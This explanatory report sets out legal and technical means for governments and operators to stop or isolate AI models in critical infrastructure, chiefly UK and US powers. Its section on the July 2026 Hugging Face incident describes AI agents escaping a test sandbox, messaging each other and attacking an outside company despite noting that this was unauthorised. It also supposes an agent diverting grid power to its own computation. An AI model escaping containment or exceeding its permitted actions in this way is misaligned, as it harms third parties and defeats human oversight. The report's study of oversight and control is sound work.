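# Government powers to shut down or isolate AI models in critical infrastructure

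## What does it mean to switch off an AI model in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, health, transport, finance and communications, whose failure would seriously harm a society. An operator is the organisation that runs one of these services, such as a grid company or a hospital trust. Operators increasingly use AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data to make predictions, answer questions in ordinary language or carry out tasks through other software. An operator that uses a large model usually depends on two other parties, a developer and a host. The developer trains the model and normally controls access to it. The host owns the data centre or cloud service where the model runs, and may be the same company as the developer.

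In 2026 members of the British Parliament and the US Congress proposed letting governments shut down or isolate an AI model in an emergency. The popular name for this is a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines the term as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that an organisation believes are contributing to a harmful event.

Switching off an AI model in critical infrastructure can involve more than pressing a single button, as Perez (2026) argues at length in *The Law of Stop*. Pressing an escalator's stop button is generally safe. A chemical plant holds heat and pressure, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, and trained staff have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. A model that helps run an essential service can raise all of these difficulties, depending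 on its role.

### Where the models sit

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the best public description of what AI does in these services. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other security agencies from seven countries. "Operational technology" is the industry's term for equipment and software that monitors or moves physical things, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The agencies sort AI uses by their distance from that machinery.

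The AI models closest to the machinery control it directly. Some modern controllers run small predictive models that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Models further from the machinery advise staff. They pick out early signs of a fault in sensor data, predict when a generator will need maintenance, or recommend actions that a person accepts or rejects. The models furthest from the machinery do software and security work on the operator's office networks. Language models and agents (AI systems that take actions through other software with little supervision) speed up business processes, and other AI tools search office and plant data for signs of intruders.

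The effect of switching off a model depends on where it is used. Staff who lose a source of advice work more slowly or with less information. A service that loses a security tool keeps running, but with weaker defences. If a controller stops in the middle of a task, something else needs to take over at once.

According to CISA and its partners, the AI models used near the equipment are mostly predictive, while language models typically stay in the business networks. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, to retain their own ability to disable AI features, and to make sure that every process can return to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance is voluntary. It gives examples of established and potential uses but does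 not count what operators have installed.

A small predictive model inside a pump controller may have no connection to any AI company, so an order to an AI developer would not affect it. The 2026 proposals mainly concern large general-purpose models that run in data centres and serve many customers at once.

### One request, from the control room and back

Suppose that a grid company uses a hosted language model to help balance electricity supply and demand, which have to match from moment to moment. Engineers still decide what the large power stations do, but the model's output controls a group of batteries, within fixed limits, without anyone approving each action. This goes further than the typical uses in the agencies' guidance. The company also has a fallback, meaning a manual procedure, older software or second model that keeps a service going when the usual model is unavailable. Here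 it is an old forecasting program and a written procedure for telephoning power stations.

Every few minutes, the company's program collects demand readings, a weather forecast and a list of available plant. It sends them over the internet with a credential, a digital key that identifies the company's account. At the host's data centre, the developer's software checks the credential and passes the data to the model. The model generates a proposed schedule for the next hour and, in this case, a request to discharge two batteries. When the company's program receives them, it sends the battery request directly to the control system and shows the schedule to an engineer, who accepts or changes it.

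Perez's central point is that an AI model does not itself move electricity. Its output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, which is conventional software that someone can stop by revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection. Perez identifies six places where a halt is possible: the model, the interfaces through which the program reaches tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors, and the power supply.

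No single party controls all of these sites. The grid company controls the interfaces to its batteries and usually the server that runs its program, unless it rents that server from a cloud company. The developer can cancel the company's account or stop the model from answering anyone. The host can switch off the machines. An engineer can reject a schedule without stopping anything. A halt at one site can leave instructions running at another.

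The grid company could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run because its trained parameters are public. If the company ran the model on its own servers, it would be both operator and host, and the developer would have nothing to switch off.

### From one credential to a whole data centre

The table sets out the available measures, from the mildest to the harshest, as they would affect the grid company.

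| Measure | What happens at the grid company | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing one credential | The program can no longer instruct one battery site | Grid company |
| Removing one tool | The program loses its link to all the batteries, but the model still drafts schedules | Grid company |
| Isolation | The model loses its connections to the company's other systems, but staff can still type questions to it | Grid company |
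| Slowing the model | Schedules arrive late or less often | Developer or host |
| Access restriction | Some or all users lose the model, which continues to exist and may run for others | Developer |
| Stopping one deployment | The installation that serves the grid company shuts down, while other customers keep theirs | Grid company, developer or host |
| Stopping the model everywhere | Every customer moves to a fallback at the same time | Developer, for the copies it controls |
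| Closing a data centre | The model stops there, and so does every other service in the building | Host or power supplier |

The order is only a rough guide to harm. Slowing a model can be worse than stopping its deployment, because a balancing schedule that arrives after the hour it covers is useless, and engineers may do better with a clean switch to the old software. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that every technical level offers both narrow and broad options. For example, a host can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Broader actions may cause more collateral disruption.

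Much of this vocabulary comes from *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for developers that discover a danger after releasing a model. Its options range from blocking individual users, to capping requests and limiting the tools a model can reach, to removing the model from the market and powering off the machines. In one hypothetical case, a developer cuts the number of requests customers may send each hour but exempts safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. Safety-critical customers not yet approved get help moving to other systems. To offer such an exemption, the developer has to know beforehand which customers provide critical services.

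The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows the phrase "deployment corrections" for its own graduated list of measures: throttling a system, disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

Some proposals would shut down more than the AI model itself. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a British amendment of May 2026 that would let a minister close data centres in an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly. Its most severe class of response includes shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic collateral damage. A government that did this would be sacrificing critical infrastructure to stop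 the AI, whereas nearly all of the current debate is about stopping an AI model to protect the infrastructure.

### Who would act, and under what power

Operators, developers and hosts can take every step in the table without government involvement. Government powers matter when a company refuses to act, cannot act, or does not know that it should.

A direction power is a legal power to order a named person to do or stop doing something, usually to protect national security or an essential service. A minister could use one to order the grid company to disconnect the model from its batteries, and the company's own engineers would do the work. An intervention power lets the state act on the system itself when the operator cannot or will not. Officials or their contractors would then cut the connection, and they would need to understand the control room well enough to avoid causing a blackout.

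A containment power, as the term applies to the 2026 proposals, would let a government order somebody to limit, isolate or shut down a particular AI model in an emergency. It can look much like a direction. For example, the emergency section of the U.S. House of Representatives' bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model, and the company would carry out the order. But a direction to the grid company changes what one operator does with the model, whereas a containment order to the developer can change what every customer can do with it.

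### Three different emergencies

Arguments about shutdown powers often run together situations that call for different measures from different people.

In one, a model malfunctions inside an operator's systems. It may have become less accurate because conditions no longer resemble its training data, or it may produce a plausible but false reading. At the grid company, the batteries start to discharge at the wrong hours. The operator is well placed to notice and has the controls, so the sensible response is to remove the battery tool and switch to the fallback. A government order is useful only if the company does not act or if the same fault appears at many operators at once. Perez imagines a much worse version, in which an agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computation and disables the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent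 would not restore the water supply immediately, because the plants would need days to recover.

In another case, a model running elsewhere attacks the infrastructure, either because a person has instructed it to or because it acts outside anyone's instructions. The grid company may not be a customer of the developer. It can defend its own network, but it cannot stop the model, and the people who could may not know that an attack is under way. If a criminal is using a commercial service, blocking the account may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its owner's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, as Feldgoise and colleagues note. An official would first have to find out where the attack comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had this kind of emergency in mind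 when he proposed British powers to halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

Gruetzemacher, writing about much larger disasters, suggests that automatic circuit breakers, like the halts that stop trading in a falling market, work best when loss of control is accidental. If an AI system is working against the people trying to contain it, they should escalate deliberately, with authorisation at each step.

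In the remaining emergency, a government judges a model too dangerous to remain available because of what it could do in the wrong hands, even if there has been no malfunction or attack. This was the stated concern when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. The grid company may lose a model that is working perfectly. *Deployment Corrections* includes a fictional case in which outsiders find ways around a model's safeguards and the developer withdraws it from everyone. The developer considers exempting approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. An operator whose model malfunctions has a safety reason to want it shut down, but in this kind of emergency the operator's interest is mostly in keeping the model running.

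### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

One event illustrates the second of these fears. During internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents built on OpenAI models escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. On 21 July, it disclosed its part in the incident and explained that the models had been looking for answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the main intrusion to an internal research model that the company had never intended to release.

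According to the independent investigation that Perez cites, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and reported no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products.

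OpenAI could have stopped its own tests at any time, but it did not understand what it was seeing. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Full shutdown powers would not have helped a government unless somebody had told it what was happening.

People disagree about how much the incident proves. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described a system "that was directed to do something, and then did it". That is a fair description of the goal, since OpenAI had told the models to find and exploit weaknesses, but it fits the means less well. A month after Thierer spoke, OpenAI published the agents' written reasoning, which includes remarks that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, yet the attack continued. No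 power, water or hospital service failed. The incident is good evidence that a model can break into a well-defended company from outside, but it provides little evidence about how models behave when they help to run a grid.

The July incident gave campaigns for emergency powers urgency and a wider audience, but legislators were already seeking such powers before OpenAI disclosed it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the American bill on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) presents the incident as showing the need for it. The draft is dated 13 July, though, and the British amendment on data centres is two months older still. More proposals followed in Britain in September, after Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had compromised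 three organisations during tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) links those incidents to a new bill that would ban superintelligent AI.

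## What can British ministers already order, and what is the government adding?

Ministers have older powers that could apply to an AI model in some circumstances, but Parliament has never passed a law specifically for shutting one down. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would give ministers a more direct power. Part 4 would let a minister, on national security grounds, order a company that runs an essential service to change its computer systems.

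Part 4 of the Bill is best treated as proposed law, because by 5 December 2026 there had been no report that the Bill had received Royal Assent, the step that turns a bill into an Act. It was, however, close to the end of its passage. UK Parliament's progress page, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, dates the Commons third reading to 16 June and the Lords committee sittings to 1 and 3 September. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* places the Bill at report stage in the Lords by the autumn. MPs debated it again in late November, after peers had added a clause on AI agents, according to *Cyber security*, Miller's column for the broadcaster LBC. Royal Assent would not necessarily bring Part 4 into force at once, because ministers usually start powers of this kind through later regulations.

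### Powers already in force

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, or NIS Regulations, are the main cyber security rules for British infrastructure. They apply to operators in health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, and to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. An operator must take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to its systems and report serious incidents to its regulator. The energy department and Ofgem, the energy markets regulator, share the regulator's role for electricity in Great Britain. They can serve an enforcement notice listing the steps an operator must take if they have reasonable grounds to believe it has failed in its duties. The maximum fine is £17 million.

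Regulators could use an enforcement notice to control an AI model indirectly. Suppose the grid company had connected its language model to the batteries with no limits on what the model could request. The regulators could decide that this fell short of the security duty and tell the company to repair or remove the connection. But a notice requires the company to have breached its duty, and there may be no breach if the company has done everything properly and the model turns out to be dangerous for reasons nobody foresaw.

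Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the Bill through its Commons committee, told MPs on 10 February that the government lacks powers to make regulated companies take the necessary action against cyber attacks (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). This seems somewhat overstated for electricity. Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets the Secretary of State (the cabinet minister responsible) order a licensed electricity company to do, or not to do, a particular thing, after consulting it. The order must aim to protect electricity installations or reduce the effects of an emergency that may disrupt supply. Ministers can use the section even when there is no attacker. Its drafters did not have software-controlled batteries in mind, and a company could dispute whether a faulty model amounts to an emergency, but a minister who expected a blackout would have a reasonable case for using it.

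The clearest example of British ministers ordering companies to drop a named supplier is in telecoms. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the Secretary of State can designate a supplier on national security grounds and then give telecoms companies "designated vendor directions", which restrict how they use its products. The minister must consider a direction necessary for national security and its requirements proportionate, and must normally consult the companies and the supplier first. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its turnover.

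The government used these powers against Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment. It announced in July 2020 that telecoms companies would have to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, and it issued legal directions to 35 companies in October 2022. The directions immediately banned the installation of new Huawei equipment in 5G networks. They also gave the companies until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei's equipment from the network core, the central part that routes traffic. That deadline was about eleven months later than the government had first planned.

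The Huawei case is a good precedent for ministers making private companies stop using a supplier whose products are otherwise legal, but it is a poor guide to emergencies. The companies had years to comply, and the old equipment kept working while they replaced it, whereas ministers may need to issue an order within hours if a model in a control room is misbehaving. The 2021 Act also applies only to providers of public telecoms networks and services, so a minister could not use it on the grid company.

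The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to energy, water, food, money, transport, communications and health services. The disruption can have any cause, including a software fault. The government can make regulations only if the emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing legislation is too slow or might be too weak to meet it.

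Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including banning an activity or requisitioning property, as long as each provision is proportionate to the emergency. They lapse after 30 days, or seven days after the government lays them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them, though the government can make new ones. Ministers could use them to order the grid company to disconnect its model, and could probably also authorise officials to disconnect it themselves, which would be an intervention power. This route is drastic, and the government did not take it even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act instead.

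The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers require a licence before anyone sends specified goods or technology out of the country, including electronically. A minister might use it to stop a British developer from supplying a model overseas. It would not help if the grid company were using an American developer's model, because the technology would be coming into Britain.

### Who could receive an order under clause 43

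Clause 43 is the core of Part 4. As introduced, it would let the Secretary of State give a direction to a "regulated person", broadly an organisation covered by the NIS rules. The grid company would almost certainly be one.

The Bill also extends those rules to organisations that matter for AI. Mondaq lists data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt (10 megawatts if they serve only their owner), larger companies that manage IT systems for others, and organisations that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electrical load. The operator of a data centre that hosts an AI model could therefore receive a direction itself. So could a firm that manages batteries for a grid company, since Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives battery storage as an example of such load.

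Regulators would also be able to designate "critical suppliers", roughly companies whose systems matter so much that an incident affecting them would probably cause significant disruption to the economy or to everyday life. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article critical of the government, argues that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company could qualify as a critical supplier. This is plausible if the company cannot easily do without the model, but less so if the model only drafts schedules that an engineer could produce with older software.

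### What a minister would have to decide, and could require

Narayan told the committee that a minister can direct an organisation only if its network and information systems have been compromised, or are under threat of compromise, and this puts national security at risk. The direction must also be "necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security". Narayan said that to judge proportionality, a minister would probably need to consider the economic and other effects on the organisation, and whether other means could achieve the same outcome.

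A direction could cover how the organisation manages its systems, what information it hands over, and whether it removes, disables or modifies particular goods or facilities. It could also require the organisation to appoint a "skilled person", an expert in system security who helps it comply. Narayan's example was an energy provider that has to clear a hostile state's hackers out of its network after intelligence reveals that they are preparing an attack. The organisation would do this work itself, so clause 43 is what the kill-switch debate calls a direction power. The skilled person is about as close as it comes to sending in outside help.

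Normally the minister would consult the organisation and give reasons. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesperson on the committee, objected that the Secretary of State would have wide discretion to skip both steps where national security is at stake. The Bill also lets ministers impose secrecy. Under Clause 44, a direction overrides any conflicting legal duty. Narayan gave the example of a company that would ordinarily have to report a weakness to its regulator. The minister could direct it to stay silent until it had dealt with the problem, so that attackers did not learn of it.

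Part 4 also has its own enforcement powers. The Secretary of State could tell a regulator to monitor whether an organisation is complying, and could have the organisation inspected. An organisation that appears to have disobeyed would receive a notification of contravention, and could then face a formal decision and a penalty. As introduced, the Bill set the maximum penalty for a company at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a large operator, that is far more than the current maximum under the NIS Regulations.

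Ministers would have to lay each clause 43 direction before Parliament unless doing so would be contrary to national security. When Spencer asked how anyone in Parliament would learn about a secret direction, Narayan promised to write. The reply, dated 19 February, is quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). It described publication as the default. For secret directions, ministers could let parliamentarians see the text in private reading rooms or could brief individual shadow ministers, but the letter described neither as a duty. Critics also want stronger appeal rights.

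### The debate on amendment 27

On 10 February the committee considered whether the Bill should spell out a power to remove components from a system. David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat MP, moved amendment 27, which would have added "a requirement to remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities" to the list in clause 43. He was concerned about Chinese espionage, particularly involving cables beneath the site of China's new embassy in London. Nobody in the debate mentioned AI models, but the amendment's wording would have suited them well.

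Narayan replied that the amendment was unnecessary because the clause already listed requirements to remove, disable or modify goods or facilities, or to modify services. The list was also deliberately open-ended, because the government could not predict every action a future threat might require. A direction could include requirements that were not on the list, provided it met the national security test.

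Before the debate ended, Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, asked about an offshore wind farm that turned out to contain switches a foreign state could trigger remotely, and whether the Secretary of State could make the energy company remove the hardware or software responsible. Narayan would not judge a specific case but expected such a situation to be in scope. The same reasoning could easily extend to AI software. Chadwick accepted the minister's reassurances and withdrew the amendment. The minister's answers are not law, but British courts can sometimes consult ministerial statements when a statute is ambiguous, and these clearly support a broad reading.

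### Vendor-related directions

In August the government proposed further measures. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that they included a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. The wording is in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (UK Parliament, 2026), published on 4 September, under the name of Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister in the Lords. A marshalled list contains proposed amendments that the House has not yet agreed, so the final text may differ.

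The main proposal is the vendor-related direction, an order controlling an organisation's use of a particular supplier's goods, services or facilities. It resembles the Huawei power but would apply across essential services. The order could ban or restrict the use of a product, forbid its installation, or require the organisation to remove or disable it. The supplier could be British or foreign. The wording doesn't mention AI, but a hosted AI model fits it because the model is a service that another company provides.

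The table compares the new power with clause 43 as the government wants to amend it.

| | Clause 43 direction | Vendor-related direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A compromise of the organisation's systems, or the threat of one, that puts national security at risk | A risk to national security that arises, or could arise, from using a supplier's goods, services or facilities |
| Who can receive it | Organisations already regulated, and others that ministers specify in regulations | Only organisations that ministers specify in regulations, even if they are already regulated |
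| What Parliament and the public learn | A copy laid before Parliament, unless contrary to national security | A published notice with a summary and reasons, and an annual report with the number of directions |

The difference in triggers matters a lot for AI. Under clause 43, a minister has to point to a compromise of the operator's systems or a threat of one. For a vendor-related direction, it would be enough that using the supplier's service could create a national security risk. If the grid company's model is working perfectly but the government no longer trusts its developer, or thinks a future update could leave the grid exposed, a vendor-related direction looks like the more natural tool. Ministers would still have to consider the order necessary and its requirements proportionate.

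Ministers would also have to consult the organisation and the supplier, so far as reasonably practicable, unless this would harm national security. The published notice could leave out anything that would harm national security or unreasonably damage a company's commercial interests. Ministers could order the recipient not to reveal that the direction exists, if they considered the secrecy itself necessary and proportionate. An operator might then have to stop using a model without telling its customers or the model's other users why.

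Another amendment would let ministers set up a mandatory referral scheme. Specified organisations would have to refer certain transactions to the government, which could then decide whether to give a direction. If the regulations covered AI contracts, a grid company might have to refer its choice of model before depending on it. This could prevent more disruption than an emergency order, since changing supplier is much easier before the model is in use in a control room.

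### Reaching beyond regulated organisations

The government also wants clause 43 to apply to organisations outside the NIS rules. Ministers could specify anyone whose activity they consider essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society in all or part of the UK. Food supply is an obvious candidate because the Bill does not currently cover it.

Ministers could also specify anyone who provides "essential goods or services", which the amendments define as those without which an essential activity would be at risk of disruption. This could include an AI developer. If the grid company depended on a hosted model, a minister could name the developer in regulations and then direct it to act if a compromise of its own systems put national security at risk. Ordering the developer to disable the model for British infrastructure customers would come very close to using a containment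 power, although the government has not presented the amendments that way.

The better the grid company's fallback, the less its service depends on the model, and the weaker the argument that the model is essential. Ministers would therefore have the most power over a developer when switching off its model would do the most damage. Orders to a foreign company could also be hard to enforce. A British minister can write to a developer in California and may be able to fine it, but British engineers do not control the machines that run the model.

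### The 28-day urgent procedure

Ministers would normally need both Houses of Parliament to approve a draft of the regulations that specify who can receive these directions. In urgent cases, the government's amendments would let a minister make the regulations immediately, with a declaration of urgency, and lay them before Parliament afterwards. They would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

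Urgent regulations can stay in force for more than 28 days without a vote, because the limit does not count time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued (formally closed between sessions), or when either House is adjourned for more than four days. Regulations made on the first day of a five-week recess could last about nine weeks.

The limit also does not apply to the direction itself, which is separate from the regulations that identify who can receive one. If the regulations lapsed, anything already done under them would remain valid, and the minister could make new regulations. A direction given on the second day would therefore appear to remain in force even if Parliament refused to approve the regulations on the twenty-eighth. A minister could withdraw it under the Bill's separate provisions for reviewing, varying and revoking directions, but the text of the urgent procedure does not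 require this.

### The AI clause of October 2026

None of these amendments mentions AI. On 12 October, after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the government announced that it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks to hospitals, utilities and other essential services, as HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, criticised the announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

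The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and further regulations to follow. Smith reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Miller, who runs technology at an AI security company, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and complains that reporting near misses remains voluntary. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

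On either reading, the clause is about finding out what happened, not switching anything off. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports that the government rejected a separate Lords shutdown amendment because Britain cannot simply turn AI off. But the Hugging Face incident showed that a shutdown power is of little use to a minister who does not know what is happening.

### Could a minister make the grid company stop using a named model?

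Under current law, a minister could probably have the model isolated in a serious emergency. The energy secretary might use the Electricity Act to order the company to disconnect it from the batteries. If that proved too slow or too weak, the government could make emergency regulations. Both powers would require a threat to the electricity supply or something similarly serious, so they would be awkward to use against a model that was working well but worried the security services.

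Part 4 would make the order easier to justify and to draft. A clause 43 direction could require the company to cut the link between the model and the batteries while letting engineers keep reading the model's schedules. A vendor-related direction could name the developer and the model and ban their use altogether. It could also require steps to protect the electricity service, such as starting the old forecasting program before the ban takes effect.

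A minister could issue the order quickly under clause 43, because the grid company is already regulated and no new regulations would be needed. The minister could also skip consultation where national security required it. A vendor-related direction would take longer unless regulations already covered the company, although the urgent procedure could remove most of the delay. The amendments require "a reasonable period" for complying with any requirement to do something, such as removing equipment, but not for complying with a prohibition. On this wording, a ban on using the model could bind the company as soon as the direction came into force, perhaps on the same day. How soon the company could safely comply would depend on engineering, and a minister who ignored this would struggle to show that the order was proportionate.

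An accident with no hostile actor, such as a fault that makes the model discharge the batteries at the wrong hours, could also meet the conditions, but only if it were serious. The government's amendments define a security compromise to include anything that compromises the "security, availability, functionality or reliability" of a system. The definition lists unauthorised access separately, so a compromise does not have to involve a hacker. Narayan also told the committee that the Bill is concerned with the outcome of a risk and not with specific actors, although nearly all the examples in the debate involved hostile states.

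The harder part is showing a risk to national security. A fault that threatened to black out a region, including its hospitals and military bases, would plausibly qualify, but a few mistimed batteries would not. British courts give ministers considerable discretion on this question. In the Rehman case, an immigration appeal decided in 2001, the House of Lords, then the highest court, treated what is in the interests of national security as largely a matter for the government's judgement. The minister would still have to explain why an order was necessary, which might be difficult if the company's engineers were already disconnecting the model. The Electricity Act and the NIS Regulations remain better suited to a serious accident that disrupts electricity without endangering national security.

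These orders would bind only the organisations that received them. If forty operators used the same model, a minister using vendor-related directions would have to direct each of them, much as the government had to direct 35 telecoms companies over Huawei.

The grid company might instead have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, with no contract and no continuing supplier. Lawyers could then dispute whether the model still counts as goods or services "provided by another person". If there were a security compromise or the threat of one, a minister would do better to use clause 43, which covers the company's own systems regardless of who supplied the software.

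## What can other governments already order?

No other country appears to have a law written specifically for shutting down an AI model in critical infrastructure. The European Union comes closest. Since August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. Australia has the strongest power over operators, because its law lets a government agency work directly on their computers. The United States has older emergency powers over electricity, communications, trade and production, but most of them could affect an AI model only indirectly.

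### American orders to the electricity industry

The US Department of Energy has two emergency powers under the Federal Power Act. Section 202(c), which dates from 1935, applies in wartime or when the Secretary of Energy determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The Secretary can then order companies to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity, or to connect their facilities temporarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a briefing for Congress, this power covers almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it repeatedly.

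The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events that led the department to issue orders under this power between 2000 and 1 October 2026, of which 23 were heat waves, storms or other weather. One order, during a Texas heat wave in 2023, lasted four hours on each of two days. A series of orders for two coal-fired units in Virginia ran from June 2017 to March 2019.

Section 202(c) covers the movement of electricity, not the software that schedules it. If the grid company were in Pennsylvania, the Secretary could order it to deliver power from its batteries at certain hours, which would override the model's schedule without changing the model. But if the model were discharging the batteries at the wrong time, the useful order would be to stop. The industry calls this curtailment, and the Congressional Research Service found no published order that tested it.

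In 2026 the department also began to use section 202(c) on data centres. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., expected its reserves to fall below 5,800 megawatts during a hot spell in May. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM make data centres and other large customers run their own backup generators from 18 to 20 May, as a last resort before cutting off supply to homes and businesses. It exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment works and similar sites. An AI model in one of those data centres would have kept running on the centre's own generators. The order does not settle whether a government could lawfully cut the power to a data centre.

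A federal appeals court narrowed section 202(c) on 11 September 2026. The case concerned the J.H. Campbell plant, an old coal-fired power station in Michigan. The state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the owner's plan to close it, but in May 2025, a week before the closing date, the department ordered the plant to stay available. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) identifies this as the department's first order under section 202(c) that no utility, state or grid operator had requested. The owner had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and its losses passed $100 million within months.

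In the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the judges held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply. The risk must also require immediate action by the department itself, because the states are normally responsible for power stations. The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains that the harm need not be imminent. A deteriorating nuclear plant that might fail in three years could justify an order now if immediate action were the only way to prevent the failure and the state would not take it. A possible shortfall is not enough without any detail about its likelihood, timing or severity. On that reading, the Secretary could use section 202(c) if engineers expected a faulty AI model to black out a region that evening, but not because of a general worry that AI might one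 day destabilise the grid.

The ruling came nearly 16 months after the order, long after it had expired, and did not end the dispute. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists another order for the same plant on 13 November, two months after the ruling. That order runs until 12 February 2027. A company that receives a questionable emergency order may have to obey it, and several later ones, before any court rules.

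Section 215A, the newer of the two powers, is better suited to computer attacks. The U.S. Congress created it in the *FAST Act* (2015). The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing, which can involve a physical attack, a solar storm or a malicious act that uses electronic communication. There must also be actual or imminent disruption that significantly harms the reliability of critical parts of the grid. The Secretary of Energy can then order any emergency measures they judge necessary, with or without notice or a hearing.

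The Secretary can issue these orders to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure in the United States, and to the bodies that set and enforce reliability standards. The Act defines that infrastructure as part of the bulk-power system, which is roughly the high-voltage grid and the large plants connected to it, and includes both physical and "virtual" assets. The Secretary could therefore order a large grid company to disconnect a model from its control system. A data centre that takes power straight from the high-voltage grid might count as a "user", but nobody has tested that reading. The section would not cover a developer that only sells access to a model.

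An order under section 215A expires after 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for another 15 days only if the President determines in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still necessary. The President must promptly tell the relevant congressional committees what the emergency is and why it justifies action. Companies can recover substantial costs through a mechanism set by the federal energy regulator if the spending was prudent and normal prices would not cover it. The government must also try to give key staff temporary access to classified information about the threat, which might let the grid company's engineers learn why they had to disconnect the model. No president is publicly known to have declared a grid security emergency.

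The word "malicious" could be hard to apply. A criminal's use of a model to attack the grid would clearly qualify, while a fault that made a model discharge batteries at the wrong hours would not. The agents in the Hugging Face incident fall between these cases, since nobody had told them to attack an outside company. A president would probably treat a similar attack on the grid as malicious, and a court would probably be slow to disagree during a blackout, but Congress did not write the definition with such agents in mind.

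### Pipelines, railways and airlines

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue security directives to transport companies, including pipeline operators, without the usual public consultation if it decides it must act immediately to protect transport security. A directive lasts no more than 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it.

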